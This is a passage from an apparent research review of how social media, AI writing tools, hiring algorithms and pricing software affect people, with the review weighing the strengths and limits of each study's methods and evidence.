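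Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 SD, with a plausible range of about 0.02 to 0.15. They equate this with a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a base of 25%, or 22% of the effect of losing a job. They also calculate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the increase in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. That estimate is much less certain because it assumes the effect stayed the same for more than a decade while Facebook changed almost completely.

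The health survey didn't record who used Facebook, which would be a serious gap in a study of individual use. The estimate here covers everyone on campus, including students who never joined but whose friends did. By September 2005 the first 100 colleges had 86 Facebook users for every 100 undergraduates. The estimate is therefore close to the population effect of a product's arrival. Students also had few similar sites to use instead, whereas many people in the later deactivation trials moved to other apps.

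Even so, the effect on a whole campus doesn't look larger than the effect on one person. It was 0.07 SD on a question about severe depression, compared with 0.09 SD on a similar question in the 2018 experiment that paid individuals to leave Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues say this is consistent with the harm coming mainly from students' own use. If other people's use did much more harm, the campus figure ought to be higher. But Facebook had changed by 2018, the participants were different, and the campus estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect between students.

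There are some signs of such an effect. Mental health worsened most among students who might compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook's arrival also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank.

The main threat to the study is that Facebook went first to selective colleges, whose students already had worse mental health. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that mental health trends differed between the groups of colleges before Facebook arrived. The estimated effect was 0.137 SD in the simplest analysis, 0.085 when they compared each college with itself over time, and 0.077 when they also allowed each group of colleges its own linear trend. They also ruled out the possibility that reduced stigma had merely made students more willing to report mental illness.

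They also compared students at the same college, in the same survey, who had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time, and found that the harm grew with exposure. This comparison doesn't depend on parallel trends between colleges. However, it cancels out any effect that everyone on campus shares, and those shared effects were the reason for studying whole campuses.

In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), Dean Eckles, a researcher who has worked for Facebook and Twitter, doubts that these checks are enough. To protect colleges' privacy, the survey's owner revealed only the semester in which each college got Facebook, leaving four groups to compare. The initial gap in mental health between the first and last groups was about as large as the estimated effect. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD, and without either the first or the last, it is no longer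 statistically significant. The result therefore relies heavily on comparing places like Harvard and Duke with community colleges.

In the earlier example, if depression was rising by a tenth everywhere, the first college would have gone from 30% to 33% without Facebook. The true effect would then be 1 percentage point, half the estimate.

Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too low, since those students had used Facebook longest and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles accepts that this could affect the size of the average, but thinks a more vulnerable group is less likely to follow the same trend as the others. The drop from 0.085 to 0.059 means that the estimate depends heavily on a single, unusual set of colleges, but it doesn't show that the finding is wrong, because the drop is small compared with the uncertainty in both numbers.

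### Australia's under-16 account ban

Australia has attempted the reverse of Facebook's rollout. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. A ban that worked would remove a teenager's friends from Instagram too, whereas a teenager who quits alone leaves them behind.

So far most of the friends are still there. According to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked another 300,000 by March 2026. But one child can have several accounts, so these totals don't show how many children left. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports a survey of 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, just before the ban and about three months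 after it. (eSafety is Australia's online safety regulator.)

| | Before the ban | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used one in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who said most people their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who said those without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
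| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Use fell less than account ownership because children can watch many videos without logging in, or borrow someone else's account. The most common reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had never asked them to confirm their age. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* also describes services that let children repeat the same age check until the result was 16 or over. When eSafety released the survey results, it still had concerns about all five platforms.

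The children's well-being, psychological distress, self-esteem and sleep did not change. This is weak evidence about how social media affects them. If giving up an account improves a child's well-being by 0.1 SD, and one child in ten gives one up, the average rises by only 0.01 SD. eSafety could not distinguish a change smaller than 0.09 SD from chance in any average score. It concludes that it is too early to judge whether the policy can achieve its aims.

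The children's comments suggest that they are affected by whether other people have social media accounts. One felt left out "since my friends and others still have the app". Another said they were missing out less than before because more friends now had no social media. A partial ban can produce both reactions, so its average effect may be a poor guide to the effect of a complete ban.

Some children also moved to other services. The share using Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as restricted, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and children used messaging apps and online games more often. But the first survey ran into the summer holidays and the second took place in term time, which probably explains why children also reported doing more homework. Because the ban applied to the whole country at once, eSafety had no unaffected group of Australian children of the same age in which to measure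 the effect of the season alone.

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) used a method called regression discontinuity to compare teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16. The two groups should be much alike except that the ban covers only the younger one, so a sudden jump in social media use at 16 would suggest that the ban was working. Among 408 adolescents, the researchers found no clear jump in daily use or in hours spent.

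However, they had chosen their sample size to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, and could easily have missed a smaller one. Between the two surveys, daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16. A simple difference-in-differences calculation would give a fall of 18 percentage points relative to the older group. Each group had too few teenagers for either result to be reliable.

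Regression discontinuity is also a poor way to detect effects that spread between people. If a 15-year-old leaves Snapchat, a 16-year-old classmate has less reason to open it, so both use it less and the gap between them stays small. An effective ban could change the habits of a whole school year but produce little difference at the age limit.

Later surveys will be more informative if platforms start to enforce the rules. eSafety plans to follow the families in its study until late 2027. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) sets out a separate four-wave study of young adolescents.

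### When is a small association negligible?

Most of the evidence on teenagers comes from surveys of their social media use and how they feel. The same survey can give many different results, because researchers have to decide which questions measure well-being, whether watching television counts as screen time, and which other differences between teenagers to adjust for. Someone who reports a single analysis may have picked, perhaps without meaning to, one that gives a striking result. To make a specification curve, researchers run the analysis with every defensible combination of these choices, or a large sample of them, and plot the estimates in order of size.

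In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski compared the results of many defensible analyses of three surveys, which covered 355,358 adolescents. One survey allowed more than 600 million such analyses, of which they ran about 20,000. Some analyses gave clearly negative associations between technology use and well-being, and others gave almost none. The median association in each survey lay between −0.005 and −0.035. By these medians, a teenager 1 standard deviation (SD) above average in technology use was at most 0.035 SD below average in well-being. Technology use explained no more than 0.4% of the variation in well-being, and regularly eating potatoes was almost as negatively associated with it. Orben and Przybylski concluded that such effects were too small to justify a change in policy.

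Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues replied in *Underestimating Digital Media Harm* (2020) that averaging social media with television, and girls with boys, could hide a strong association in one group. Their own specification curve analysis, published in 2022, found median associations of −0.11 to −0.24 between social media use and mental health among girls.

They also objected to some of the adjustments. If social media keeps a girl awake and the lack of sleep makes her depressed, adjusting for sleep removes part of the harm from the estimate. But if she already sleeps badly and scrolls because she is awake, leaving sleep out counts the harm from poor sleep as harm from social media. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish the two cases, so a specification curve may include many wrong analyses alongside the right one. The median then summarizes researchers' choices and isn't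 necessarily the best estimate.

Following the same teenagers over time helps with this problem. In *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) used annual surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne to compare those who spent more than two hours a day on social media with those who spent less than one, after adjusting for sleep, bullying and mental health in the year before. A year later, the heavier users had 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 people (plausible range 2.7 to 9.9) and 4.9 more cases of poor well-being. Among girls aged 12 to 13, the difference in depressive symptoms was 10.8 per 100 (plausible range 2.7 to 18.9). The overall results for anxiety and self-harm were inconclusive.

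An association of six more depressed teenagers in every hundred is about the same size as one that explains 0.4% of the differences in well-being, although it sounds far more serious. The Melbourne figures imply that roughly 28% of heavier users and 22% of lighter users had high depressive symptoms. If the two groups were equally large, hours of use would explain about 0.5% of the variation in who had them. The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. Heavier use raised the risk of depressive symptoms by 49% among boys and 22% among girls, but it added 5.8 cases per 100 boys and 6.7 per 100 girls, because fewer boys had symptoms to begin with.

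Much of the disagreement over whether the association is negligible is about how to describe it. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that even reviews of reviews find only small associations. Six extra cases per hundred would matter a great deal to a health service if heavy use causes them, but causation is harder to establish. Vijayakumar and colleagues could adjust only for what they had measured. A family crisis between two surveys, for example, could make a teenager both more depressed and more likely to scroll. The researchers also had to fill in at least one missing answer statistically for 79% of their participants.

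Haidt also argues that surveys can miss aggregate harm because they compare heavy and light users in the same society. Suppose social media lowered every teenager's well-being by 0.1 SD, regardless of how much they used it, because classmates no longer met after school. Heavy and light users would be equally affected, so the surveys would show no association between use and well-being.

This is a sound reason not to treat a small association as an upper limit on the harm. But it is not evidence that the hidden harm exists, and on its own it could be used to explain away any null result. Only data on whole groups gaining or losing a platform can test it. The best test so far, the Facebook rollout, did not show an effect clearly larger than the one found in individuals.

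### Counting AI-assisted papers

Researchers can examine what people wrote instead of asking them. But few authors disclose that they used AI, and software that tries to identify individual AI-written documents is unreliable. It is easier to estimate the share of AI-assisted papers in a large collection.

The excess vocabulary method borrows from the study of epidemics, in which researchers compare the number of deaths with the number they would have expected from earlier years. Here they count papers that contain words chatbots favour, such as "delve". Suppose that, going by the trend before ChatGPT, 1% of abstracts should contain such a word, and 11% do. If AI is the only reason for the jump, the share of AI-assisted abstracts is

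a = (p − q) / (s − q),

where p is the observed share containing the word (11%), q is the expected share (1%), and s is the share of AI-assisted abstracts that contain it. Nobody knows s, but it can't exceed 100%, so at least 10% of the abstracts must be AI-assisted. If only half of AI-assisted abstracts contain the word, the answer is about 20%. Researchers can raise the lower limit by counting abstracts that contain any of a whole set of such words.

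*Delving into LLM-Assisted Writing in Biomedical Publications through Excess Vocabulary* (Kobak and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to millions of biomedical abstracts and estimates that AI helped with at least 13.5% of those published in 2024. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) cites Liang and colleagues, who used a different method and found signs of AI in up to 22% of computer science papers by late 2024.

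New topics can also make words more common, as the pandemic did with "coronavirus", so researchers look for words that reflect style rather than subject. People may also pick up the new words themselves. Kosch and colleagues report that Yakura and colleagues found the same words becoming more common in academics' podcast conversations. An author who has started saying "delve" may write it without using AI, which would make the estimate too high.

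Authors can also delete words that suggest they used AI. In papers from CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, "delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then back to 0.06 in 2026. An estimate based on that word alone would imply that researchers had stopped using AI. But use of "underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 to 1.23. A list of telltale words therefore needs replacing often, and a falling estimate may only mean that authors or chatbots now use different words.

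### Forty-four years of conference papers

Knowing how many authors use AI doesn't show whether their writing has become more alike. To find out, Kosch and colleagues analyzed the full text of 14,262 CHI papers from all 44 conferences between 1982 and 2026. They compared 2024–2026 with the previous three years, then compared that change with every earlier change over the same length of time.

The papers became harder to read, with longer words and denser sentences. Most of these shifts were the largest in the conference's history. But vocabulary became about 19% more varied, measured by how long a text runs before it starts repeating words, and sentence lengths did not become more uniform. Kosch and colleagues concluded that CHI writing had not homogenized. They contrast this with an analysis of 880,000 texts from other settings, in which Sourati and colleagues found that writing had become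 more uniform.

The conclusion goes further than most of the evidence, which describes variety within a single paper. If a chatbot gave every author the same rich vocabulary, each paper would score well even though the papers were alike. Only one measure directly tests whether papers share more phrases. Kosch and colleagues took 25 papers from each year and calculated the share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper. That share averaged 0.39% between 2009 and 2020, rose to 0.42–0.45% in 2021–2025, and returned to 0.39% in 2026.

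This is a small rise, and AI probably didn't start it. The first authors who could have made wide use of chatbots submitted their papers in September 2023, for the 2024 conference, but longer words had already begun to spread in 2021 or 2022. An analyst who compared only 2020 with 2025 might have blamed ChatGPT for a trend that was already under way. Kosch and colleagues think AI accelerated the change, which is plausible but hard to prove. CHI replaced its page limits with a word limit in 2021 and published 1,703 papers in 2026, up from 637 in 2022. Many of the new authors may write differently, and Kosch and colleagues did not follow the same authors over time.

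The researchers tested whether new research topics could explain the change. A statistical model using only function words such as "of", "into" and "while" could tell papers published before 2024 from later ones fairly well, scoring 0.864 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they split the papers at 2014, where they expected no change, the score was 0.581. "Delve" also spread in papers that never mentioned language models, so papers about chatbots were not the only cause.

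Another check found that an apparent decline in shared phrases in recent years came from how the publisher laid out its pages. The publisher's copyright notice was in 80% of the 25 papers sampled for 2020, but in only 6% of papers from 2019. When the researchers removed the notices, the decline disappeared.

None of these measures compares the papers' ideas, which could grow more alike even while the wording stays varied.

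### What scientists choose to study

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked for convergence in research topics across 41.3 million natural science papers. They identified the papers whose authors had used AI in the research itself. Most of these authors used machine learning to analyze data, and the papers go back decades before ChatGPT, so the study provides little evidence about writing with a chatbot.

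Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But together their papers covered about 4.6% less ground, measured by how far apart an embedding model placed them. Scientists who built on the same AI work also engaged with one another 22% less. As in the short-story experiment, a tool that helps each user may narrow what the group produces.

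Selective adoption could explain part of this. AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists in those areas are more likely to use it, and they might have clustered around the same problems anyway. Productive scientists with large laboratories may also adopt new methods first, which would make AI's benefit to individual scientists look larger than it is. An embedding model may rate papers as similar because they describe similar software, even when one is about proteins and the other about galaxies, although comparing papers within the same field reduces this problem.

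A narrower range of topics among papers that use AI doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range for science as a whole. If AI lets a few hundred teams study something that nobody could study before, their papers will resemble one another but still add a new topic. A stronger test would track the range of topics across all papers in each field, with or without AI, and compare fields that adopted AI early with similar fields that adopted it late. If the early adopters narrowed first and the late adopters narrowed after adopting AI, it would be much less likely that the narrowing merely reflected which kinds of scientists use AI.

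## Records of decisions by deployed algorithms across firms

To measure how often several deployed systems fail the same person, researchers need records that link each person to every system's decision about them. Such records are rare because each company normally sees only its own decisions. Sending the same prompts to many models shows how the models answer, but not what happens to real people.

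### The failure matrix

Toups and colleagues arrange these records in a failure matrix. Each row is a person and each column is a system. A cell contains 1 if the system got that person's case wrong and 0 if it got it right. Here is an invented example:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A product-level evaluation averages one column at a time, which gives error rates of 25% for A and 50% for both B and C. Ben's row contains only failures, which makes his case a systemic failure. Unlike Ana and Chloe, he can't switch to a system that works for him.

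Toups and colleagues filled in their matrices with real data from an earlier audit of commercial AI services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. The auditors had run three services on each of eleven standard test sets every year from 2020 to 2022. The rows are therefore test items, such as voice recordings and customer reviews, and one person may have supplied many of them. The error rates are now only of historical interest because the services are so old, but evaluators could use the same method on current services.

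On a test set of 2,000 recordings of people saying a single digit, Microsoft's system got 21.7% wrong, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If the errors had been independent, all three systems would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472). They actually all failed on 12.9%. When Microsoft's system got a recording wrong, the other two both got it wrong 59% of the time, compared with the 12% expected if errors were independent.

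In all eleven test sets, the three systems failed together more often than this baseline predicts. But the ratio of observed to expected failures can be misleading when errors are rare. On a larger set of 30,000 recordings, the same companies' systems had error rates of 1.5%, 1.5% and 4.3%, and all three failed on 0.2%. That is roughly 200 times the expected rate, but only about 60 recordings. An evaluator should therefore report the difference between the observed and expected rates as well as the ratio.

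Toups and colleagues also looked at which errors disappeared when a system improved. On average, 27% of a system's errors were on items that both its rivals also got wrong, but only about 10% of its corrections were on those items. For example, Amazon's error rate on a set of 12,000 Chinese reviews fell by 2.5 percentage points between 2020 and 2021, but the number of reviews that all three systems got wrong stayed the same. Amazon's system corrected 78 of those reviews and began misjudging 78 others that its rivals already got wrong.

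Items that every system gets wrong may be the hardest to fix. Some may have the wrong answer recorded in the test set, so a better system would still appear to fail on them.

### Are some cases simply harder?

Difficult items could also explain why the systems failed together, as unusual CVs could in the earlier hiring example. Suppose 15% of the digit recordings are so unclear that each system gets 94% of them wrong, and each does well enough on the rest to keep its overall error rate unchanged. Even if the systems err independently within each group, all three will fail on 12.9% of the recordings, the same as the observed rate.

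Toups and colleagues fitted a similar model to their test sets. To match the results, about a quarter of the items would typically have to be around 3.5 times as error-prone as the average. They consider this extreme, but a test set could easily contain a sizeable minority of mumbled words or ambiguous faces.

They also checked whether the systems failed on items that people find difficult. In one test set, ten people had labelled the emotion in each photograph. The systems failed together more often on photographs that people disagreed about, but even when people agreed, the systems failed together more often than the baseline predicts. How difficult people find the items therefore explains only part of the overlap.

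The evidence from medical images is more mixed. Two AI models and two dermatologists judged whether the skin lesions in 656 photographs were malignant, and their answers were checked against biopsies. On the 356 images that both dermatologists got right, the models were both wrong about as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. On the 155 that both dermatologists got wrong, the models were both wrong more often than would be expected.

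The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, so shared failure isn't unique to AI. But the models' overlap varied with skin tone: they failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected on the darkest skin and 1.5 points less often than expected on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no clear difference by skin tone. The comparison included only two models and two dermatologists, so it justifies further study but doesn't support general conclusions about either group.

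Correcting for difficulty by estimating it from the systems' own errors can hide real similarity if the systems are too much alike, as Jo and colleagues found with OpenAI's models. This correction also hid similarity among 40 models of one type that predicted people's incomes, until the researchers added other types. An evaluator correcting for difficulty therefore needs very different systems in the matrix, or a separate measure of which cases are hard.

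### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* applies this approach to decisions about real people. Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened every application.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from people chosen at random from its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1 and recommended those above 0.5. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants.

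The researchers count everyone else as rejected. This is reasonable for positions that attract thousands of applications, but the researchers could not see whom employers interviewed or hired. Some employers also divided the scores into several grades instead of using a yes or no.

pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for other employers. Someone who played badly because the phone kept ringing could therefore carry the same poor results into almost a year of applications.

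### Testing each position separately

US regulators use a "four-fifths rule" to identify hiring practices that may be discriminatory. They divide each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that an employer selects, by the highest rate of any group. A ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant is evidence of adverse impact and can prompt an investigation.

Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which indicates no problem by this measure. Bana told HR Dive that pymetrics had published audits of its combined data to show that its tools had no measurable bias.

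Combining results across positions can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. One model recommends 40 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white applicants, and the other does the reverse. Each model's recommendations fail the four-fifths test, but the combined rate is 50% for each group. The second model's higher recommendation rate for Black applicants doesn't help a Black applicant who wants the first job.

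The researchers therefore tested each position separately, leaving out any with fewer than 30 applicants from the group in question.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended across all positions | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 of 772 (10.6%) | 47 of 883 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those positions had treated the group like the most-selected one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

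Some large gaps will appear by chance when hundreds of positions are tested, so these figures include a correction for that. Without the correction, 136 positions would show an adverse impact on Black applicants instead of 82. Only four positions had an adverse impact on white applicants.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race, so the true number of affected people is probably higher. Adverse impact doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and the researchers couldn't tell whether an employer could have met the same business need with a less discriminatory model.

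This part of the study shows that an evaluator can miss a harm by combining too much data as well as by looking at too little. The official example for New York City's law on hiring algorithms also appears to merge results from several employers. But testing each position separately doesn't show what happens to one person across many applications.

### Rejected everywhere

According to Fortune (2026), of the people who applied to ten positions, pymetrics rejected 4% from all ten. Only 522 people in the data applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5% to 6%. Many more people, 35,712, applied to four positions, and 10% of them received no recommendations.

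The researchers calculated their chance baseline by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to, then averaging these products over everyone who had applied to the same number of positions.

If every position rejected the average 41.8% of its applicants, the baseline would be about 3.1% for four applications and 0.02% for ten. The researchers' baseline differs somewhat because rejection rates vary between positions. The observed rate was above their baseline for every number of applications they examined, and the overall difference was far too large to be due to chance.

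In a few cases, the same model assessed an applicant twice, because 42 models served more than one employer. This was too rare to explain much of the result. More often, different models gave similar weight to the same game results.

Here too, differences between applicants could explain much of the overlap. Suppose half of applicants have a 67% chance of rejection at each position, and the other half have a 17% chance. Even if every employer decides independently, 10% of people who apply to four positions will get no recommendation, which matches the observed rate. For ten applications, the same assumptions give about 0.9%, so explaining the observed 4% this way would require some applicants to have a rejection chance above 67%.

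The records can't show whether people with poor odds would have been bad at the jobs or were only bad at the games, because the researchers had no separate measure of applicants' ability. They also couldn't estimate difficulty from the models, because all the models came from pymetrics.

The chance baseline may also be too low because people often stop applying once they find a job. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and a coin toss decides whether each gets a recommendation. All 50 who fail apply for another job, but only 25 of the others do. If a coin toss decides the second result too, 25 of the 75 people with two applications will have failed both times. That is 33%, but an analyst would expect 25% from the two jobs' 50% rejection rates.

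### Applying to every position

The researchers could avoid this problem because pymetrics' models always give the same score to the same game results. They asked pymetrics to run the game results of 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through every applicable model. This covered 939 people and 495 models, regardless of where those people had applied or when they had stopped.

Even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 of the 495 models, so people who had failed everywhere they applied might have succeeded with other employers.

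But nobody applies for hundreds of different jobs, and many of the recommendations would be for jobs in another country or profession. The researchers therefore also ran a more realistic version, which limited each person to the models that had actually screened them and any others that had screened some of the same applicants as those models. This raised the average number of models available to a person from 1.23 to 145.

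They then drew applications at random from each person's set. The share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently. By this measure, 10 applications to pymetrics' clients gave about as much protection as 4 independent ones. Applicants might not realise this, since each employer appears to offer a fresh chance.

The simulation supports the claim that the models' decisions overlap, but it still can't distinguish unsuitable applicants from misjudged ones or show how many people would remain unemployed. pymetrics can recommend any number of applicants, but employers have limited vacancies. Hedden and Raghavan's objection therefore applies, because less overlap in the models' rejections might only change who goes without a job.

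### A comparison without a common vendor

To find out whether employers that don't share a vendor also reject the same people, the researchers reanalyzed an experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who had sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. People made some of the decisions and software made others, and few of the companies probably shared a vendor.

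| Applications sent | Number of fictitious applicants | No callback, expected by chance | No callback, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Overall, the difference between the observed and expected rates could easily be due to chance (p = 0.69). The researchers suggest that the excess rejections in pymetrics' data may therefore be specific to centralized algorithmic screening.

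This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues deliberately made their CVs about equally appealing to measure discrimination. Real applicants differ much more, and recruiters tend to reject the same weak candidates even when they decide independently. The experiment removed most of the differences between applicants, and so removed a major reason for rejections to overlap.

Kline and colleagues generally didn't send the same CV to several positions, so the researchers formed each fictitious applicant by grouping CVs that shared a name, race, gender and several other characteristics. Two CVs from the same "applicant" could differ in address and other details. The callbacks also concerned only entry-level jobs, while pymetrics screened people for jobs up to director level.

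A better comparison would follow real applicants across employers that screen by hand or use several vendors. Researchers would need those employers, or a regulator, to link the records.

Other hiring software may also behave differently from pymetrics' games. A program that reads CVs has different information about each applicant, and its vendor may update it more often. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* that companies are now building hiring tools on language models and agents. The pymetrics records end in 2022, before such tools became common. They are good evidence that one vendor's decisions overlapped across employers, but evaluators can't apply the rate of overlap to the whole labour market.

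### When both petrol stations use software

Hiring algorithms can combine to harm a job applicant only if the applicant deals with several of them. But a driver who buys petrol from only one station can still pay more because of how that station's pricing software interacts with the software at the station across the road.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses data from German petrol stations, which have to report price changes to a public authority almost immediately. AI pricing software became widely available in Germany in 2017, but there was no public record of which stations used it.

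The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in four aspects of each station's pricing: how many times a day it changed prices, how fast it responded to competitors, how it reacted to oil prices, and how it reacted to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may also have better managers, so simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had. They did this because a brand's headquarters may subsidize software for all its stations, whatever their local circumstances. This method, called instrumental variables, works only if the brand's decision affects a station's profits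 solely through the software. It would fail if headquarters had introduced a new pricing policy at the same time.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Clark and Ershov (2023) summarize the results of their study with colleagues. Adopting pricing software raised a station's margin, the difference between its retail and wholesale prices, by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where every station had adopted the software than where none had. Margins did not rise where only some of the stations had adopted it.

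A 2021 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues gives more detail on markets with two stations. When both adopted the software, their average margin rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, and their average price rose by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of a 50-litre tank of fuel. When only one adopted it, neither margins nor prices changed detectably. A regulator who tested the software at one station while its competitor still set prices by hand would probably have concluded that it was harmless to drivers.

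A likely explanation is that the software makes price cuts less profitable. If two stations both charge €1.50 per litre and one cuts its price to €1.48, it will attract extra customers until the other notices. But if the other station's software matches the cut within minutes, the first gains almost nothing and has little reason to try again. Where all the stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase.

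In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. The delay would be consistent with the programs gradually learning that price cuts are unprofitable, without anyone agreeing to fix prices. But it also left more time for other things that affect margins to change.

The researchers couldn't see which software each station had bought, so the stations may have used different programs, and this isn't necessarily a case of algorithmic monoculture. Two quite different programs could both learn to match price cuts. If competitors did use the same program, its vendor might also combine their data, which would raise a separate concern about coordination.

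The study's main weakness is that the researchers had to infer which stations used the software. In the draft, they used three signs of adoption instead of four, classified about 30% of stations as adopters, and found an average margin increase of 9%. The average effect therefore depends considerably on how they identify adopters. The increase of almost 40% when every station adopts the software varies less between the two versions, although the later figure also includes markets with three stations.

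*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) uses better data, from Swedish petrol stations between 2021 and 2023, that show which algorithm each station used and when. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were somewhat lower on average, although they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This doesn't necessarily contradict the German result, because with so few adopters, most were probably competing with stations that didn't use AI, and Assad and colleagues didn't find higher margins in that situation either. Simpler algorithms, which follow fixed rules, were common in Sweden, and in markets with two stations they seemed to respond to price cuts faster than people did.

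## Measuring total time and dependence across AI products

An AI company can count the minutes people spend with its own chatbot, but not the minutes they spend with other companies' chatbots. Suppose three companies each check on anyone who uses their companion chatbot for more than two hours a day. Someone who spends 90 minutes a day with each of the three is talking to chatbots for four and a half hours, and none of the companies will notice. If that person drops one chatbot and spends the time on another, the company that made the dropped chatbot will record an improvement, even though the person's total time hasn't changed.

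Adding up companies' figures doesn't show how many people are dependent on AI products overall. If two companies each find a million dependent users, together they have found between one and two million people, depending on how many appear in both counts. Neither count includes people whose use is excessive only when added up across products.

### Time, unwanted time and harm

Long hours aren't necessarily harmful, since someone may spend three hours a day with a chatbot to learn Spanish. To measure attention capture, researchers therefore need evidence of how much time people would choose to spend. Dependence, by contrast, usually means distress at losing access to a product or a feeling of being unable to manage without it. A person who uses the product for only ten minutes a day could have either.

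*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a system's effects on people's behaviour from its effects on their emotional lives. It adds that emotional harm can build up over weeks in which no single reply would fail a safety test. The word "addiction" needs particular care. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that did not show either true psychological attachment to chatbots and robots or a distinct behavioural addiction.

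### Letting people limit themselves

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured unwanted use by letting people restrict their own use in advance. In 2020, 1,933 American adults installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on their screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day.

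A randomly chosen 60% of participants could set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to decide a day ahead how much time they wanted to spend. Nobody paid them to set limits, but in the last three weeks 78% had limits that would have restricted their usual use.

Separately, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the six apps over three weeks. The main purpose was to reveal habits. After the payments ended, the bonus group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes a day less for the three weeks after that. The reduction during the bonus period doesn't measure unwanted use, because someone might happily give up an enjoyable hour for $2.50.

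| Change in minutes per day | Time limits | Bonus, while paid |
|---|---|---|
| The six apps on the phone | −22 (16%) | −56 (39%) |
| Other apps on the phone | +12 | no detectable change |
| The six services on other devices, by participants' own estimates | +4 | −8 |

With limits, more than half of the time people saved on the six apps went to other apps on the same phone. If their estimates for other devices are right, their total screen time fell by only about 6 minutes a day. A company that had data only on its own app would have counted the whole reduction as time freed for the user.

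To estimate how much use came from self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues started with the limits' effect in the first three weeks, a cut of 24 minutes a day, and then allowed for habit. They estimated that a lasting extra minute of use a day creates enough habit to add about half a minute, which adds another quarter of a minute, and so on, roughly doubling the original effect. Removing self-control problems would therefore cut use of the six apps by about 48 minutes a day, or 31%.

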